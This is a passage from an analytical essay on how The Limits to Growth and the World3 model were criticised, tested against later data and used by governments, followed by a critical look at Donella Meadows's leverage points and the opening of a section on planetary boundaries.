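The Limits to Growth had anticipated some of this criticism. World3 has no general variable for technology because contraceptives, high-yield grain and oil rigs affect different sectors, so the book tested such advances separately. In simulations with plentiful resources, pollution stopped growth instead. Markets do less to curb pollution than to relieve scarcity, since a factory often pays nothing for the damage its waste does. Nordhaus accepted this, and wrote that taxes or tradable quotas could in principle make polluters pay, but that legislators had "proved immune to these ideas". By then he thought that limits to growth, if they came, would more likely come from waste or political failure than from resource depletion.

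Forrester, Low and Mass answered Nordhaus's 1973 paper in *The debate on World dynamics* (1974). Lane, himself a system dynamics researcher, complains in *New truths begin as heresies* (2019) that Nordhaus still seemed to have trouble with stocks and flows in 1992. Despite his criticism, Nordhaus credited the MIT team, in an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, with trying to make explicit and quantitative what people had grasped only as an impression.

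Cole and colleagues at the University of Sussex published a critique of the world models in 1973. They objected to the assumptions and warned against "computer fetishism", the habit of giving a computer's output more authority than the assumptions behind it deserve. The MIT group replied in the same volume. *The Limits to Growth* had already partly answered the objection in 1972, arguing that politicians also rely on incomplete information and intuition, and that a model at least puts its assumptions on paper, where others can attack them. That is a good argument for building the model, but it doesn't make the assumptions more accurate, and a reader who sees only the graphs can't easily tell which curves were guesses.

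Later critics have made the same point. *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) cites work showing that World3 is sensitive to its parameters and starting values. World3's modelers usually reply that different numbers change the date and height of the peak but seldom the pattern of growth followed by collapse. In 1992 they reported that overshoot and collapse had been by far the most frequent outcome in thousands of runs. But modelers choose which runs to try, so the share that end in collapse is not the probability of collapse. Even if they are right about the pattern, the date remains uncertain, and a government needs it to decide how quickly to act.

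### Projection or prediction

Lane insists that the world models "did not forecast". *The Limits to Growth* left the vertical scales off its graphs so that readers would look at the general behavior and not the numbers. It said the model would be used "only to answer questions about behavior modes, not to make exact predictions". Yet a few pages later it said that, without major change, population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest".

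This is a conditional prediction with a loose date. The executive summary of *Beyond the Limits*, the 1992 sequel, goes further and calls collapse within "another few decades" the most likely result if nothing significant changes. The authors seem to have been confident about the pattern they predicted but to have had very little confidence about when it would occur.

Many critics attacked *The Limits to Growth* for a prediction it never made. Turner found journals, newspapers, textbooks and a United Nations report claiming that the book had forecast collapse or the exhaustion of resources by 2000. Some critics had taken figures from one column of a table of resource lifetimes and ignored the next column, which allowed for larger reserves. Supporters can also treat the model's runs as dated forecasts. *Resource limits are leading to today's wars* (Tverberg, 2026) reprints the base scenario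 and says that forecasts since the 1970s had placed the present troubles "about now".

### Tests against data

Turner, a researcher at Australia's national science agency, compared three of the runs with data from 1970 to 2000. Earlier data would have been a poor test, because the model had been calibrated with them. The standard run fitted best overall. In 2000 it was within about 5 percent of the observed food supply per person and within 15 percent of industrial output per person. It also matched world population closely, but only because errors in the birth and death rates cancelled out. Literacy, one of Turner's measures of services, grew more slowly than services did in the model. The stabilized run fitted badly, with a population about 25 percent too low.

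Gaya Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, repeated the comparison with newer data and the 2004 version of World3. The article is based on her thesis of the same title, published under the surname Branderhorst (2020), which compares ten variables with four scenarios. She hypothesized that the standard run would fit best, but the doubled-resources and comprehensive-technology scenarios came closest, and the stabilized world was again the furthest off. One of the two best-fitting scenarios ends in a sharp decline and the other in a moderate one, and the data could not distinguish between them.

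Branderhorst calls the close agreement between the data and all four scenarios a testament to the model's accuracy. This agreement is also the main weakness of the test, because if four different futures all fit the past fairly well, the fit is little help in predicting which one will happen. Branderhorst notes that several variables diverge significantly only after 2020, and that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking.

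The fishery in the first section has the same problem. If it had started with twice as many fish, the fleet's catch would have been the same until the year the smaller stock ran out. Someone would have to measure the stock to tell the two cases apart earlier. In World3, the stock of resources is among the quantities researchers know least about.

The stabilized run departs from the others early, so Turner and Herrington could show that the world had not followed it. A good fit to the data before 2000 also matters, because a model that had got population or industrial growth badly wrong in that period would deserve little trust in its later projections. But both comparisons test how well World3 describes growth. They cannot confirm the mechanism that made the book famous, by which growth turns into collapse.

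In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) refitted the model. They selected 35 parameters, varied them one at a time, kept whichever value most reduced the total error, and repeated the process. For each of eight variables, they divided the typical gap between model and data by the average of the data, then combined the results into one error score. The refit lowered this score by 18 percent, from 0.332 in the standard run to 0.272.

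The improvement was uneven. The model fitted industrial output, pollution and services better than before, but fitted food, resources and human welfare worse. The food comparison used yearly growth rates, and its error of 1.11 means that the model's typical miss was larger than the average growth rate. Some of the new parameter values are also implausible, such as a delay of 116 years before pollution takes effect, up from 20, and labor force participation of 102 percent. An algorithm that adjusts this many parameters can reduce the error without making the model describe the economy any better.

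The refitted model still ends in collapse, which Nebel and colleagues place between 2024 and 2030 and attribute to resource depletion. They caution against relying on the timing of the peak and add that the fitted relationships hold only while the curves are rising, since societies would reorganize in a collapse. The standard run fit their data slightly better than the doubled-resources run, the opposite of Herrington's ranking. The choice of data may explain the difference. Nebel and colleagues used carbon dioxide in the air to represent all pollution and fossil fuel use to represent all resources, and those two sectors determine whether a run ends through pollution or depletion.

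### The downturn due in this decade

The model's projections with early dates have already failed. In the base run of 1992, as Nordhaus reports it, food per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40 percent over the next three decades, and industrial output per person starts to decline around 2010. Nebel and colleagues saw slower growth in world industrial production by 2023 but no turning point. A 40 percent fall in food per person would have reduced total world food output by more than a tenth, despite population growth since 1994. But Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, found no decline in cereal or meat production up to 2023.

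Warm also checked the refitted model in a guest post on a blog. He entered the published parameters and got the same result, a collapse of industrial output in 2025 or earlier. The sharp industrial downturn in Nebel and colleagues' main run had not occurred by January 2026, although the window they gave runs until 2030. World vehicle production in 2025 was near its 2017 peak, though vehicles are a narrow measure of world industry. German industrial production had been falling slowly since 2017 or 2018, but that decline was regional.

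Warm still thinks the world is near its limits. He blames the miss on economic data distorted by the pandemic. He raised the model's initial stock of resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes so that its industrial output would match vehicle production, which delays the projected decline. Warm concedes that any of three resource values might be right, depending on how many vehicles the world builds between 2026 and 2028.

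If industrial output doesn't peak when the model projects, anyone can postpone the projected peak by assuming a larger stock of resources, because nobody knows the stock's true size. A stricter test would take the resource figure from geological estimates, as Turner did with a high and a low value, and keep it fixed when the next few years of industrial data come in.

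## What governments did with The Limits to Growth and the Global 2000 Report

Governments had to react to *The Limits to Growth* long before anyone could check its projections. In Britain the reaction began before the book came out, because Forrester had already published *World Dynamics*. In July 1971 Alan Cottrell, chief scientific adviser to Edward Heath's Conservative government, told senior colleagues that Forrester's approach was "the most important development of its kind since Keynes' General Theory". This was high praise, because British governments had based their economic policy on Keynes's ideas since the war. Seefried's *Towards The Limits to Growth?* (2011) quotes the remark from government files.

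Heath allowed Cottrell to study whether Britain could build its own world model. *Simulating the global environment* (Turnbull, 2018), a chapter excerpted on the blog All Our Yesterdays, describes a Cabinet Office meeting that September. Cottrell told the civil servants that the model would require £50,000 and four staff. One replied that the Treasury already used a more sophisticated econometric model for forecasting. The others still liked the idea and proposed further work.

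In 1971–72 the British government also set up an interministerial Committee on World Future Trends in response to *World Dynamics* and *Blueprint for Survival*, a manifesto in the magazine *The Ecologist* that called for small self-reliant communities and state control of population. The committee concentrated on what might hurt Britain, and identified population growth in developing countries and Britain's dependence on imported food and raw materials. Seefried found that criticism of growth played no part in its work. The committee considered how a trading nation could secure its supplies if the world kept growing, a problem British ministers had the power to do something about, whereas Forrester and the Meadows team had asked how the world could stop growing.

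In Britain, the Labour opposition was preoccupied with strikes and avoiding unemployment, and only small groups on its fringes questioned growth. The Liberals promised "controlled economic growth" in their February 1974 manifesto, but they were a small party.

### Quality of life in West Germany

In West Germany, criticism of growth reached both main parties. Erhard Eppler, a prominent Social Democrat, embraced The Limits to Growth and argued that rich countries' preoccupation with growth would be devastating for poor ones. His central term was "quality of life", which he refused to define but connected with freedom, solidarity and better public services. Willy Brandt, the chancellor and party chairman, thought calling for zero growth mocked people in poverty. But he accepted that growth measured only by quantity did damage, and the party put "a better quality of life" in the title of its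 1972 election manifesto.

The Christian Democrats, then in opposition, preferred "qualitative growth". Richard von Weizsäcker told their 1972 conference that economic growth was "not an absolute value, but a dependent variable" and had to respect the natural conditions of life. According to Seefried, the formula let the party absorb ecological and social criticism without giving up the market economy, whose success in the 1950s was the party's main claim to credit.

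Both phrases shifted the argument from the amount of economic growth to the kind. *The Limits to Growth* had objected to the amount. A party that promised better growth could agree with most of the complaints about pollution and waste without trying to limit growth. The phrases also had no unit of measurement. Voters can see that growth was 2 percent when the government had promised 4, but nobody could show that a government had missed its target for quality of life.

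Politicians were already talking about the quality of life before *The Limits to Growth* appeared. Lyndon Johnson had done so in 1964, and the Christian Democrats had adopted the idea, along with environmental protection, in 1970–71. Brandt's government had also created an environmental department in the Interior Ministry before the book came out. The book probably made such ideas more popular and gave them scientific backing, which is conceptual use. In 1972 the government acknowledged a basic tension between environmental protection and economic growth. When the economic crisis came in 1974–75, some politicians and officials treated that tension as a reason to hold environmental policy back.

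Herbert Gruhl, a Christian Democratic member of parliament, drew the conclusion that the party leaders avoided. He wanted a strong state, if necessary a dictatorship, to control population and restrict consumption. Such a state would have had the authority to impose limits, but no democratic party could campaign for it. Gruhl left the Christian Democrats and helped found the Greens.

### The objection from the Global South

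Latin American scientists raised a different problem while the MIT team was still at work. In mid-1971 Dennis Meadows presented World3 to about twenty of them in Rio de Janeiro. They replied that two-thirds of humanity already lived with the kind of crisis the model projected for the future, and that a global equilibrium would make existing inequalities permanent. *The limits to growth and development?* (Melsted, Mody and colleagues, 2026) quotes a February 1972 letter in which Carroll Wilson, an MIT professor and Club of Rome member, warned the Club's founder that the study's implications for poor countries were "very disturbing". The Club added a commentary to the book that placed the main responsibility on developed countries, but the model still treated the world as one unit.

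Arithmetic shows why the objection was hard to answer. In the 1970s, average income in developed countries was about 12 times that in developing ones. If growth stopped everywhere, the ratio would stay at 12 to 1. If developing countries caught up completely while world output stayed constant, average income in developed countries would have to fall by more than two-thirds, assuming they held a quarter of the world's people. *The Limits to Growth* gave no rule for choosing among these outcomes and those in between.

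After the Rio meeting, nineteen researchers, mostly from Argentina, Brazil and Chile, began building the Latin American World Model at the Fundación Bariloche, an Argentine research foundation. The Club of Rome paid for a feasibility study, and a Canadian development agency became the main funder. Rather than extrapolate trends, the team first described a society that would meet everyone's basic needs, then calculated whether each region could reach it. For each region, the model divides labor and capital among food, housing, education, capital goods and other goods and services to maximize life expectancy at birth.

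The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, examined the results in OTA's *Global Models, World Futures, and Public Policy* (1982).

| Run | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard, with equal distribution within each region | Latin America meets basic needs by the early 1990s and Africa by 2008; in Asia food production falls behind population |
| Rich countries give Africa and Asia up to 2 percent of their output | Little change |
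| Technical progress fades to nothing between 1980 and 2000 | The economies of Africa and Asia collapse |
| Existing distribution of income | Developing countries would need growth of 10 to 12 percent a year to meet the same dates |

The last run is the strongest part of the team's case. An economy that grows by 10 percent a year doubles in about seven years, and the team considered such rates unattainable. Redistribution therefore did far more in the model than foreign aid. But the model did not refute the idea of physical limits, because it assumed that resources were unlimited and would never cost more to obtain. It also assumed that every country followed the best available policy from 1980 onward. OTA noticed that the team's conclusions were more hopeful than its results, particularly for Asia.

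The Latin American model came closer than *The Limits to Growth* to giving governments a target they could share. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, commissioned an expanded version, and in 1976 its World Employment Conference formally adopted basic needs as a major goal of development. Officials can count calories, houses and school places country by country. But the conference could not order anyone to redistribute income, and although it received the model warmly, it might have chosen the same goal without it. That same year the military seized power in Argentina, and the coup overshadowed the study's publication. The foundation that built the model had 220 full-time employees and had depended mainly on government money.

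The United Nations also commissioned a model from the economist Wassily Leontief to test whether physical limits would prevent it from meeting its existing growth targets. The model showed no insurmountable limits before 2000. However, the minimum targets would leave the income ratio between rich and poor countries at 12 to 1, because populations in poor countries were growing too fast. Reducing the ratio to about 7 to 1 by 2000 would require developing countries to grow by roughly 7 percent a year. These results at least concerned a target that the General Assembly had adopted and could revise.

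### A world model for the Joint Chiefs of Staff

The Club of Rome wanted its next model to be more useful to policymakers. Mihajlo Mesarovic in Cleveland and Eduard Pestel in Hannover built the World Integrated Model, which divided the world into ten regions and let users choose policies and compare the results. In one test, a low fixed oil price led to a severe economic decline in rich countries once the oil ran out. Gradual price rises left producers and consumers better off, but still higher prices hurt everyone. Such results were much more useful for choosing a policy than a graph of world population. Mesarovic's team promoted the model energetically and demonstrated it by satellite link to prime ministers and other officials in at least 18 countries.

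By 1982 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had their own version of the model, and the Department of Agriculture and the Bureau of Mines were using the model too. According to OTA, military planners had defined four possible worlds: continued current trends, conflict between the superpowers, cooperation between them, and a world in which they had to share power with other countries. The planners intended to use the model's projections in their long-range strategic appraisal, beginning with the 1982 revision. Like the British committee, they wanted to prepare for world trends and had no plan to change them.

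### The Global 2000 Report

Unlike *The Limits to Growth*, the *Global 2000 Report* began as a request from a head of government. In May 1977 President Jimmy Carter directed the State Department and the Council on Environmental Quality, his environmental advisers, to examine probable changes in the world's population, resources and environment up to 2000. He gave them one year and said that their work would be the foundation of the government's longer-term planning.

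Thirteen federal agencies took part in the Global 2000 Report. The study team linked the agencies' existing models, which exposed contradictions. The economic projections assumed that wheat prices would fall by 0.6 percent a year, while the food projections had prices rising by 2.1 percent. Two projections could also count the same barrel of oil, one for transport and the other for generating electricity. The team admitted that the government could not give its president a consistent set of projections. It still considered the general findings sound: if trends continued, the world in 2000 would be more crowded, more polluted and less stable ecologically.

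The Global 2000 study was planned for one year but took three. *The Influence of Limits to Growth and Global 2000* (Lerner, Fujikura and colleagues, 2016) bases its account of the delay on an article by Gerald Barney, who directed the study. According to Barney, the team had a draft within six months, but the review lasted two years, mostly because hostile reviewers wanted to alter the findings. Pressure from White House public relations staff, who feared more bad news during Carter's reelection campaign, led to fourteen drafts of the summary and nine months of extra delay. Barney was a party to this dispute, and he also conceded that the agencies' models were unreliable. The Office of Technology Assessment also attributes the delay to incompatible agency computers and trouble transferring tapes.

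The government released the Global 2000 Report on July 24, 1980, a little over three months before Carter lost the election to Ronald Reagan. The report projected trends but made no explicit recommendations, because Carter had not asked for any. Marion Clawson, reviewing it for Resources early in Reagan's term, found it "seriously flawed". The team had published the agencies' projections and then, in a long chapter on the environment, repeatedly called them inadequate. The gloomy summary was also hard to reconcile with projections of more food per person worldwide and an 18 percent rise in life expectancy in poor countries, though the report also projected a 19 percent fall in food per person in Central Africa.

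Carter received the recommendations in a separate document, *Global Future: Time to Act*, in January 1981, days before he left office. Clawson thought that if the original study had appeared on schedule, the resulting policies would have been in place for two years and hard for Reagan to remove. That is plausible, but Carter might not have adopted such policies while he still had an election to win.

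Reagan had said during the campaign that nobody could foresee what technology would bring. According to a 1984 policy statement, the administration had disagreed in 1981 with the Global 2000 report's "call for governmental supervision and control". The report had not explicitly called for this, so the administration may have had the later recommendations in mind. Senator Charles Mathias and 84 other members of Congress wrote to the president in favor of acting on those recommendations. A 1983 resolution asking the executive branch to improve its long-range projections never passed. Reagan's White House did want information about trends and started regular briefings for the president and cabinet, but these dealt mainly with the United States.

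### Barriers inside the government

The OTA review of 1982 examined why federal agencies made so little use of long-range global analysis. It reproduced a list of ten reasons from a 1979 paper for the State Department. The reasons included that officials are short of time and have changed jobs or lost interest before a model is ready, and that modelers produce results officials find incomprehensible or irrelevant. The list also said that departments keep to their own subjects, senior officials give no support, and neither Congress nor the public cares about the distant future. These are the opinions of experienced people, and nobody had measured how much each barrier mattered.

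The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded that the main deficiencies were institutional, citing a consulting firm's study with the same finding. But it also wrote that World3 was too simplified and aggregated to generate detailed policy recommendations. Other global models shared this limitation, and better coordination between agencies would not have removed it.

The U.S. government did use narrower projections. The Global 2000 Report said that decisions on billion-dollar federal programs were based partly on the agencies' own forecasts. It also said that agencies used forecasts to justify and defend their programs, so some of this use was symbolic.

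Proposals for reform included a new White House office to judge how budget items would affect long-term global trends. The rules of the House of Representatives already required its standing committees to "undertake futures research and forecasting" within their jurisdictions, but did not require them to use any particular figure when they wrote a law.

### What participants remembered

Lerner and colleagues tried to find out what the two reports had changed in American environmental policy. Few official documents cite either report, so the researchers relied mainly on interviews with eight people from government, universities and environmental groups, conducted between December 2015 and February 2016. Four other people declined to take part. The researchers also used speeches, memoirs, congressional records and academic work.

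One study found that *The Limits to Growth* and the *Global 2000 Report* had limited influence. They made environmentalists, officials and some executives more aware of global problems, but did not turn the economy toward sustainability. One interviewee, Richard Frandsen, a counsel to the House Energy and Commerce Committee from 1977 to 2009, had never heard of *The Limits to Growth* until the researchers contacted him. He did know *Global 2000*, and credited it with informing the congressman behind the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, which aims to reduce pollution at its source. This is the most specific domestic effect in the study, but the only evidence for it is Frandsen's recollection.

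Most of the influence the researchers describe was indirect. Gus Speth, who had supervised Global 2000 as chairman of Carter's environmental council, founded the World Resources Institute in 1982. The institute briefed senators, including Al Gore and John McCain, and supported the World Commission on Environment and Development, known as the Brundtland Commission after its chair. In 1987 the commission published the most widely used definition of sustainable development. Speth said that nearly every problem in Global 2000 later became the subject of a major international agreement, and that the institute may have been the report's most important result in the United States.

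Speth knew these events first-hand, but he was judging two of his own projects. The report may not have caused the agreements that followed it, because scientists and governments had other reasons to worry about the same problems. The evidence linking *The Limits to Growth* to the Brundtland Commission is even weaker. One interviewee thought that Gro Harlem Brundtland probably knew Jørgen Randers, a co-author of the book, because Randers ran Norway's largest business school. Lerner and colleagues ask readers to treat the interviews as "informed opinions rather than statements of fact". Drafts of a treaty or bill from before and after its drafters read the report would be much better evidence.

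The interviewees were more confident about the obstacles. An environmental bill might need the support of four or five congressional committees. Politicians face voters every two, four or six years, but the benefits of acting may take decades. Companies that depended on growth encouraged doubt, and few Americans wanted any control on growth. People who had spent their careers promoting environmental protection may tend to blame such obstacles rather than the reports. But Jonathan Lash, who succeeded Speth at the institute, said that decision-makers now see the reports as largely wrong. The researchers add that most environmentalists no longer think in terms of limits to growth and prefer to focus on protecting the systems that support life.

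### Interests and form in the two reports

The fishery example suggested keeping a warning's form the same and testing whether the response changes with what people would lose by acting on it. Two episodes come close to such a test. The Limits to Growth was the same book in 1975 as in 1972, but by then West Germans could see that zero growth might mean unemployment, and sympathy for it faded. President Carter praised the findings of the Global 2000 Report, but the Reagan administration rejected it within a year of its release. The form of the warnings cannot explain either change. The German case fits the explanation based on interests, but Reagan's rejection owed at least as much to a belief in technology and small government.

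Neither episode shows that governments would have ignored a warning written as a specific limit, because neither government was offered one to accept or refuse. Carter was very receptive, but he had the report for six months in office and the recommendations for only a few days. Political interests were partly responsible for the lack of a specific limit, however, since staff in Carter's own White House had helped to delay the report for fear of losing votes.

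The World Integrated Model is the best evidence that a model's form affected whether governments used it. Unlike World3, it separated the regions, let officials test their own policies, and was used by the Pentagon and two civilian agencies. But the Joint Chiefs could run their four scenarios without asking anyone to consume less.

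## Donella Meadows's list of leverage points and what it can guide

The officials who used world models in the 1970s and 1980s mostly wanted to prepare for trends, and seldom asked where they could intervene to change them. Donella Meadows tried to answer that question for systems in general by looking for leverage points, places where a small change could lead to a large shift in how a system behaves. According to *Learning from Nature with System Dynamics* (2026), a post on the science blog Azimuth, Meadows drew up a first list of nine at a meeting on international trade in the early 1990s. Her essay *Leverage Points* (1999) lists twelve, ranked by how much she thought each could change a system.

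### Twelve places to intervene

In *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, Abson, Fischer and colleagues (2017) sorted Meadows's twelve leverage points into four groups of three. They called two of the groups, parameters and feedbacks, shallow and the other two, design and intent, deep. The table starts with the point Meadows considered weakest and takes its examples from the fishery in the first section.

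| Rank | Place to intervene | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers, such as taxes, subsidies and standards | Parameters | A fee on each landed tonne |
| 11 | Buffers, or stocks that are large compared with their flows | Parameters | 1,000 tonnes of fish instead of 500 |
| 10 | Physical structure | Parameters | The number and size of harbors |
| 9 | Delays | Feedbacks | A fish count every year instead of every five |
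| 8 | Balancing loops | Feedbacks | No fuel subsidy, so that scarce fish cost more to catch |
| 7 | Reinforcing loops | Feedbacks | A tax on profits, so that owners buy fewer new boats |
| 6 | Information flows | Design | Skippers see the whole fleet's catch each week |
| 5 | Rules | Design | A boat that has landed its share must stop |
| 4 | Power to change the system's structure | Design | Skippers may form a cooperative and write their own rules |
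| 3 | Goals | Intent | A lasting catch instead of the largest catch this year |
| 2 | The mindset, or paradigm, behind the goals | Intent | The belief that fish belong to whoever catches them |
| 1 | Power to transcend paradigms | Intent | Readiness to give up any such belief |

Meadows ranked numbers last because people argue about them endlessly while the system behaves much as before. Buffers and physical structure can matter a great deal, but they are slow and expensive to change once built. She thought that slowing a reinforcing loop usually does more than strengthening the loop meant to contain it. If the fleet in the fishery grows by 2.5 percent a year instead of 5, the fish last until year 36 instead of year 22.

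The design of a system determines who knows what, what people are allowed to do and who can change the rules. The system's goals shape all of this, and they come from beliefs that people seldom state. *Reconnecting with nature for sustainability* explains that in conservation, for example, the share of land under protection is a parameter, a legal right of species to persist would be part of the design, and respect for nature is an intent.

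### Household electricity at four levels

Suppose 100 households each use 3,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a year at 20 cents per kWh, and that a price rise of 10 percent makes them use 2 percent less. A tax of 2 cents per kWh then reduces their total use from 300,000 to 294,000 kWh. (These figures and the others about the 100 households are illustrative.)

A visible meter changes the flow of information. In *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows repeated a story about nearly identical houses near Amsterdam, some with the electricity meter in the basement and others with it in the front hall, where residents passed it every day. The households with the meter in the hall used about 30 percent less electricity. To get the same reduction with a tax, the government in this example would have to raise the price by 150 percent, if households kept responding at the same rate. But the story is an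 anecdote, and a meter that saved only 2 percent would reduce electricity use no more than the 2-cent tax.

Now suppose that 40 of the households are tenants whose landlords pay for the electricity. The tax gives these tenants no reason to save, and a meter in the hall shows them electricity use that they don't pay for. The tax therefore saves 3,600 kWh instead of 6,000 until a new rule makes tenants pay for what they use. But under that rule, landlords have less reason to buy efficient refrigerators because they no longer pay for the electricity.

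The utility's goal matters too. If it earns 5 cents on every kWh, the saving of 6,000 kWh costs it $300, or $300,000 if 100,000 households save at the same rate, so it has a reason to encourage consumption. A regulator could fix the utility's revenue in advance, regardless of how much it sells, and pay a bonus for savings that inspectors can verify. The utility's goal rests on a widespread belief that people should be able to use as much electricity as they can afford.

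In this example, the deeper levels limit what a tax can achieve. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs*, a review of research on the United Nations development goals, describes a similar nested hierarchy, in which intent shapes design, design shapes feedbacks, and feedbacks determine which parameters people can adjust. But the deeper levels also depend on the shallower ones. A rule making tenants pay their own bills would save nothing if electricity were free.

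### How Meadows ranked the points

Murphy (2022), in *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?*, found that the order of Meadows's list rests on her arguments, her long experience and comments from colleagues rather than on data. Other authors have cited Meadows's essay thousands of times, but Murphy knew of no work that had validated or seriously criticized the original ranking. Meadows herself called the list "a work in progress" and warned that it was no sure recipe for finding leverage points.

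The order also changed between versions. In her first list, as Azimuth gives it, Meadows placed material flows above both kinds of feedback loop. In the 1999 list, she placed the structure of material stocks and flows below both. She may have had good reasons to move it, but no experiment or set of cases required her to.

The ranking fits the results from World3, where doubling the resources only led to a different collapse, while the run that ended growth avoided collapse. But the modelers still represented the new goal with numbers, such as a desired family size of two children.

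### Attempts to test it

In *Leverage Points in Systemic Change, an Empirical Evaluation of Meadows Taxonomy*, Vodonick tried to test the list directly. In 2012 and 2013 he studied three cohousing communities in northern California, where residents share land and facilities and try to make decisions by consensus. He interviewed residents about conflicts over children, dogs, illness and strangers, then matched the resulting changes to Meadows's points. All the changes fell among the four highest points, and he concluded that the list had "empirical validity".

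The study can't show that deeper points have more effect. Vodonick selected moments that residents remembered as turning points and had no comparable set of changes at shallow points. He also had to decide where each change belonged on the list. One community gave up consensus after years of frustration. Vodonick accepted that this was plainly a change of rules, but he classified it as a change of paradigm because it altered the community's basic values. If a change moves up the list whenever its consequences are large, the points at the top will always appear more powerful.

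The fishery has the same difficulty. Doubling the stock of fish, which ranks eleventh, gains six years, and halving the fleet's growth rate, which ranks seventh, gains fourteen, in line with Meadows's ranking. But a 50-tonne quota imposed in time saves the fish altogether, and a quota is a number, the lowest-ranked leverage point. A new quota could reasonably be called a rule instead, but cutting an existing quota from 60 tonnes to 50 only changes a number, and it stops the fishery from losing 10 tonnes of fish a year.

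Restoring the Skjern, a Danish river, shows how much a physical change can do. Engineers had straightened it in the 1960s and drained its marshes for farming, but within 25 years the farmland was barely worth maintaining. Between 1999 and 2002, Denmark turned 19 kilometers of canal back into 26 kilometers of winding river. Birds and otters returned, and ten times as many salmon came to spawn. Physical structure ranks only tenth on Meadows's list, though the works were expensive and followed a decision that the valley should serve wildlife and visitors as well as farming. The new goal and the new riverbed both contributed to the recovery, and the list offers no way to work out how much each contributed.

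A proper test would also need a common measure of effort, because a leverage point is supposed to produce a large effect from a small change. Nobody has established how much persuasion is equivalent to a 2-cent tax. Azimuth describes methods for calculating how a modeled system responds to different parameters or stronger feedback loops. But system dynamics diagrams do not include rules, power, goals or mindsets, so researchers can calculate least about the points Meadows ranked highest.

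### What researchers have done with the list

*Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, by Dorninger, Abson and colleagues, is the largest review of how the points appear in research. They searched for empirical papers on making food and energy systems more sustainable, reduced 1,906 results to 301 papers, and classified the interventions in each. Parameters accounted for 41 percent of the classifications, feedbacks for 17 percent, design for 37 percent and intent for 5 percent. They concluded that researchers rarely address deep leverage points. This is true of goals and paradigms, but the 37 percent for design includes rules, information and power, which Abson's scheme also counts as deep.

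Dorninger and colleagues measured where researchers proposed to intervene, not how much each intervention achieved, so their results cannot confirm that deeper interventions work better. They do give a reason to expect shallow interventions to disappoint. When a machine becomes more efficient, using it becomes cheaper, and people may use it more, which cancels some of the saving.

Later researchers have applied the idea to conservation (Arponen and Salomaa, 2023, *Transformative potential of conservation actions*) and to planning for climate adaptation (*Leverage points for resilience*). *Towards a collaborative interdisciplinary systems approach to urban food system transformation*, a project on city food, gives examples at all four levels: how a canteen displays its meals, how it buys food, how it is funded, and whether its purpose is profit. But the project found no standard method for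 identifying leverage points from qualitative evidence, so two teams could study the same city and recommend different interventions without either having made a mistake.

### Who can change a paradigm

The points that Meadows ranked lowest are the easiest to turn into policy. An electricity tax meets all five conditions from the first section. A legislature can adopt it, meters record the quantity, the tax sets a price, households share the task by deciding how much to save, and the utility has to add it to every bill. The belief that people may use whatever they can afford meets none of these conditions, since it is held by many people and no office can amend it.

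This may explain part of what Dorninger and colleagues found. In the papers they reviewed, policymakers were the most common group expected to act, at 44 percent. Dorninger and colleagues attribute the choice of interventions partly to researchers' methods and how they frame problems. But a researcher who wants to advise a ministry also has good reason to study taxes and standards, because a ministry can change them.

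The problem also affects international environmental policy. The intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity adopted the idea of leverage points in its 2019 global assessment. That assessment and a later synthesis list eight of them. One is "visions of a good life" that put less weight on economic growth and more on trust, care and creativity. Like the West German parties' promises of a better quality of life, these visions are hard to measure, and a government could endorse them without changing any budget.

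Meadows also thought that systems resist change more strongly at the higher points. Effort spent there can therefore achieve less than effort spent lower down, even if her ranking is correct. If the electricity tax has an even chance of passing, its expected saving is 1 percent. A campaign that would cut use by 30 percent if it changed people's outlook would need a 1-in-30 chance of success to match that.

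Murphy answers that leverage depends on who is trying to use it. A policymaker can change a rule much more easily than a student activist can, so the activist may do better to look for a feasible way to influence the policymaker. This makes the list more practical, because its users start with a particular person and work out what that person can change. It also shows that someone can sometimes act on a high-ranked point. The regulator in the electricity example can change the utility's goal because the utility is a single organization whose revenue depends on the regulator's decisions.

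### Whether small changes lead to deeper ones

Supporters of shallow measures can argue that these measures may also cause deeper change. Abson and colleagues allowed that adjusting a parameter or feedback might change how people think, and through that a system's goals, but they considered this interaction a crucial gap in knowledge. *Earth stewardship* likewise argues for studying policies and social norms together, since a single policy is easier to enforce but unlikely to bring broad change alone.

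One of Vodonick's communities provides a small example. It had a rule against dogs, but someone who sublet a student member's home for the summer brought a friendly one, which stayed the whole time. Later a resident's partner wanted to move in with a dog, and the community replaced the ban with a committee that assessed each dog and its owner. The evidence that the first dog's stay led to this change comes from residents' recollections, and the resident might have asked for the change anyway. The arrangement broke down when some approved dogs began barking at visitors, and a longtime member who was afraid of dogs dropped out.

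In *‘Chains of leverage’ as way to identify and foster transformative potential* (2025), Riechers, Schaal-Lagodzinski and colleagues developed the argument into a method. They define a chain of leverage as a set of parameters, feedbacks, rules and goals that strengthen one another, and look for a missing or weak part that someone could supply or strengthen. A small change could then help establish a new goal if the other parts of the chain supported it.

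Riechers and colleagues' main example is farming around Jimma in southwestern Ethiopia, where nearly 90 percent of about 3 million people live in rural areas. The national government wants higher productivity and more cash income, while local people have long shared labor and knowledge through customs that help keep their livelihoods secure. The researchers found one chain of influences behind each aim and concluded that the government's institutions were eroding the local customs. This is mostly evidence that change spreads from goals to everyday practice, the opposite of what supporters of shallow measures need to show. The researchers drew on six years of research in the area, but they judged the strength of each influence from their knowledge of the region rather than measuring it. In this example, advice to change the dominant goal could be addressed to the government, which wrote that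 goal into a national growth plan it can revise.

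## Planetary boundaries and their place in international and national policy

Meadows ranked numbers last on her list of leverage points, but in 2009 Johan Rockström of the Stockholm Resilience Centre and 28 other scientists proposed numerical limits for the whole planet, called planetary boundaries. Their paper, *A safe operating space for humanity*, named nine processes that keep the Earth stable and suggested limits for seven of them. *The Limits to Growth* had lacked both quantities that scientists can measure and stated limits for them.

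### Nine processes and their latest readings

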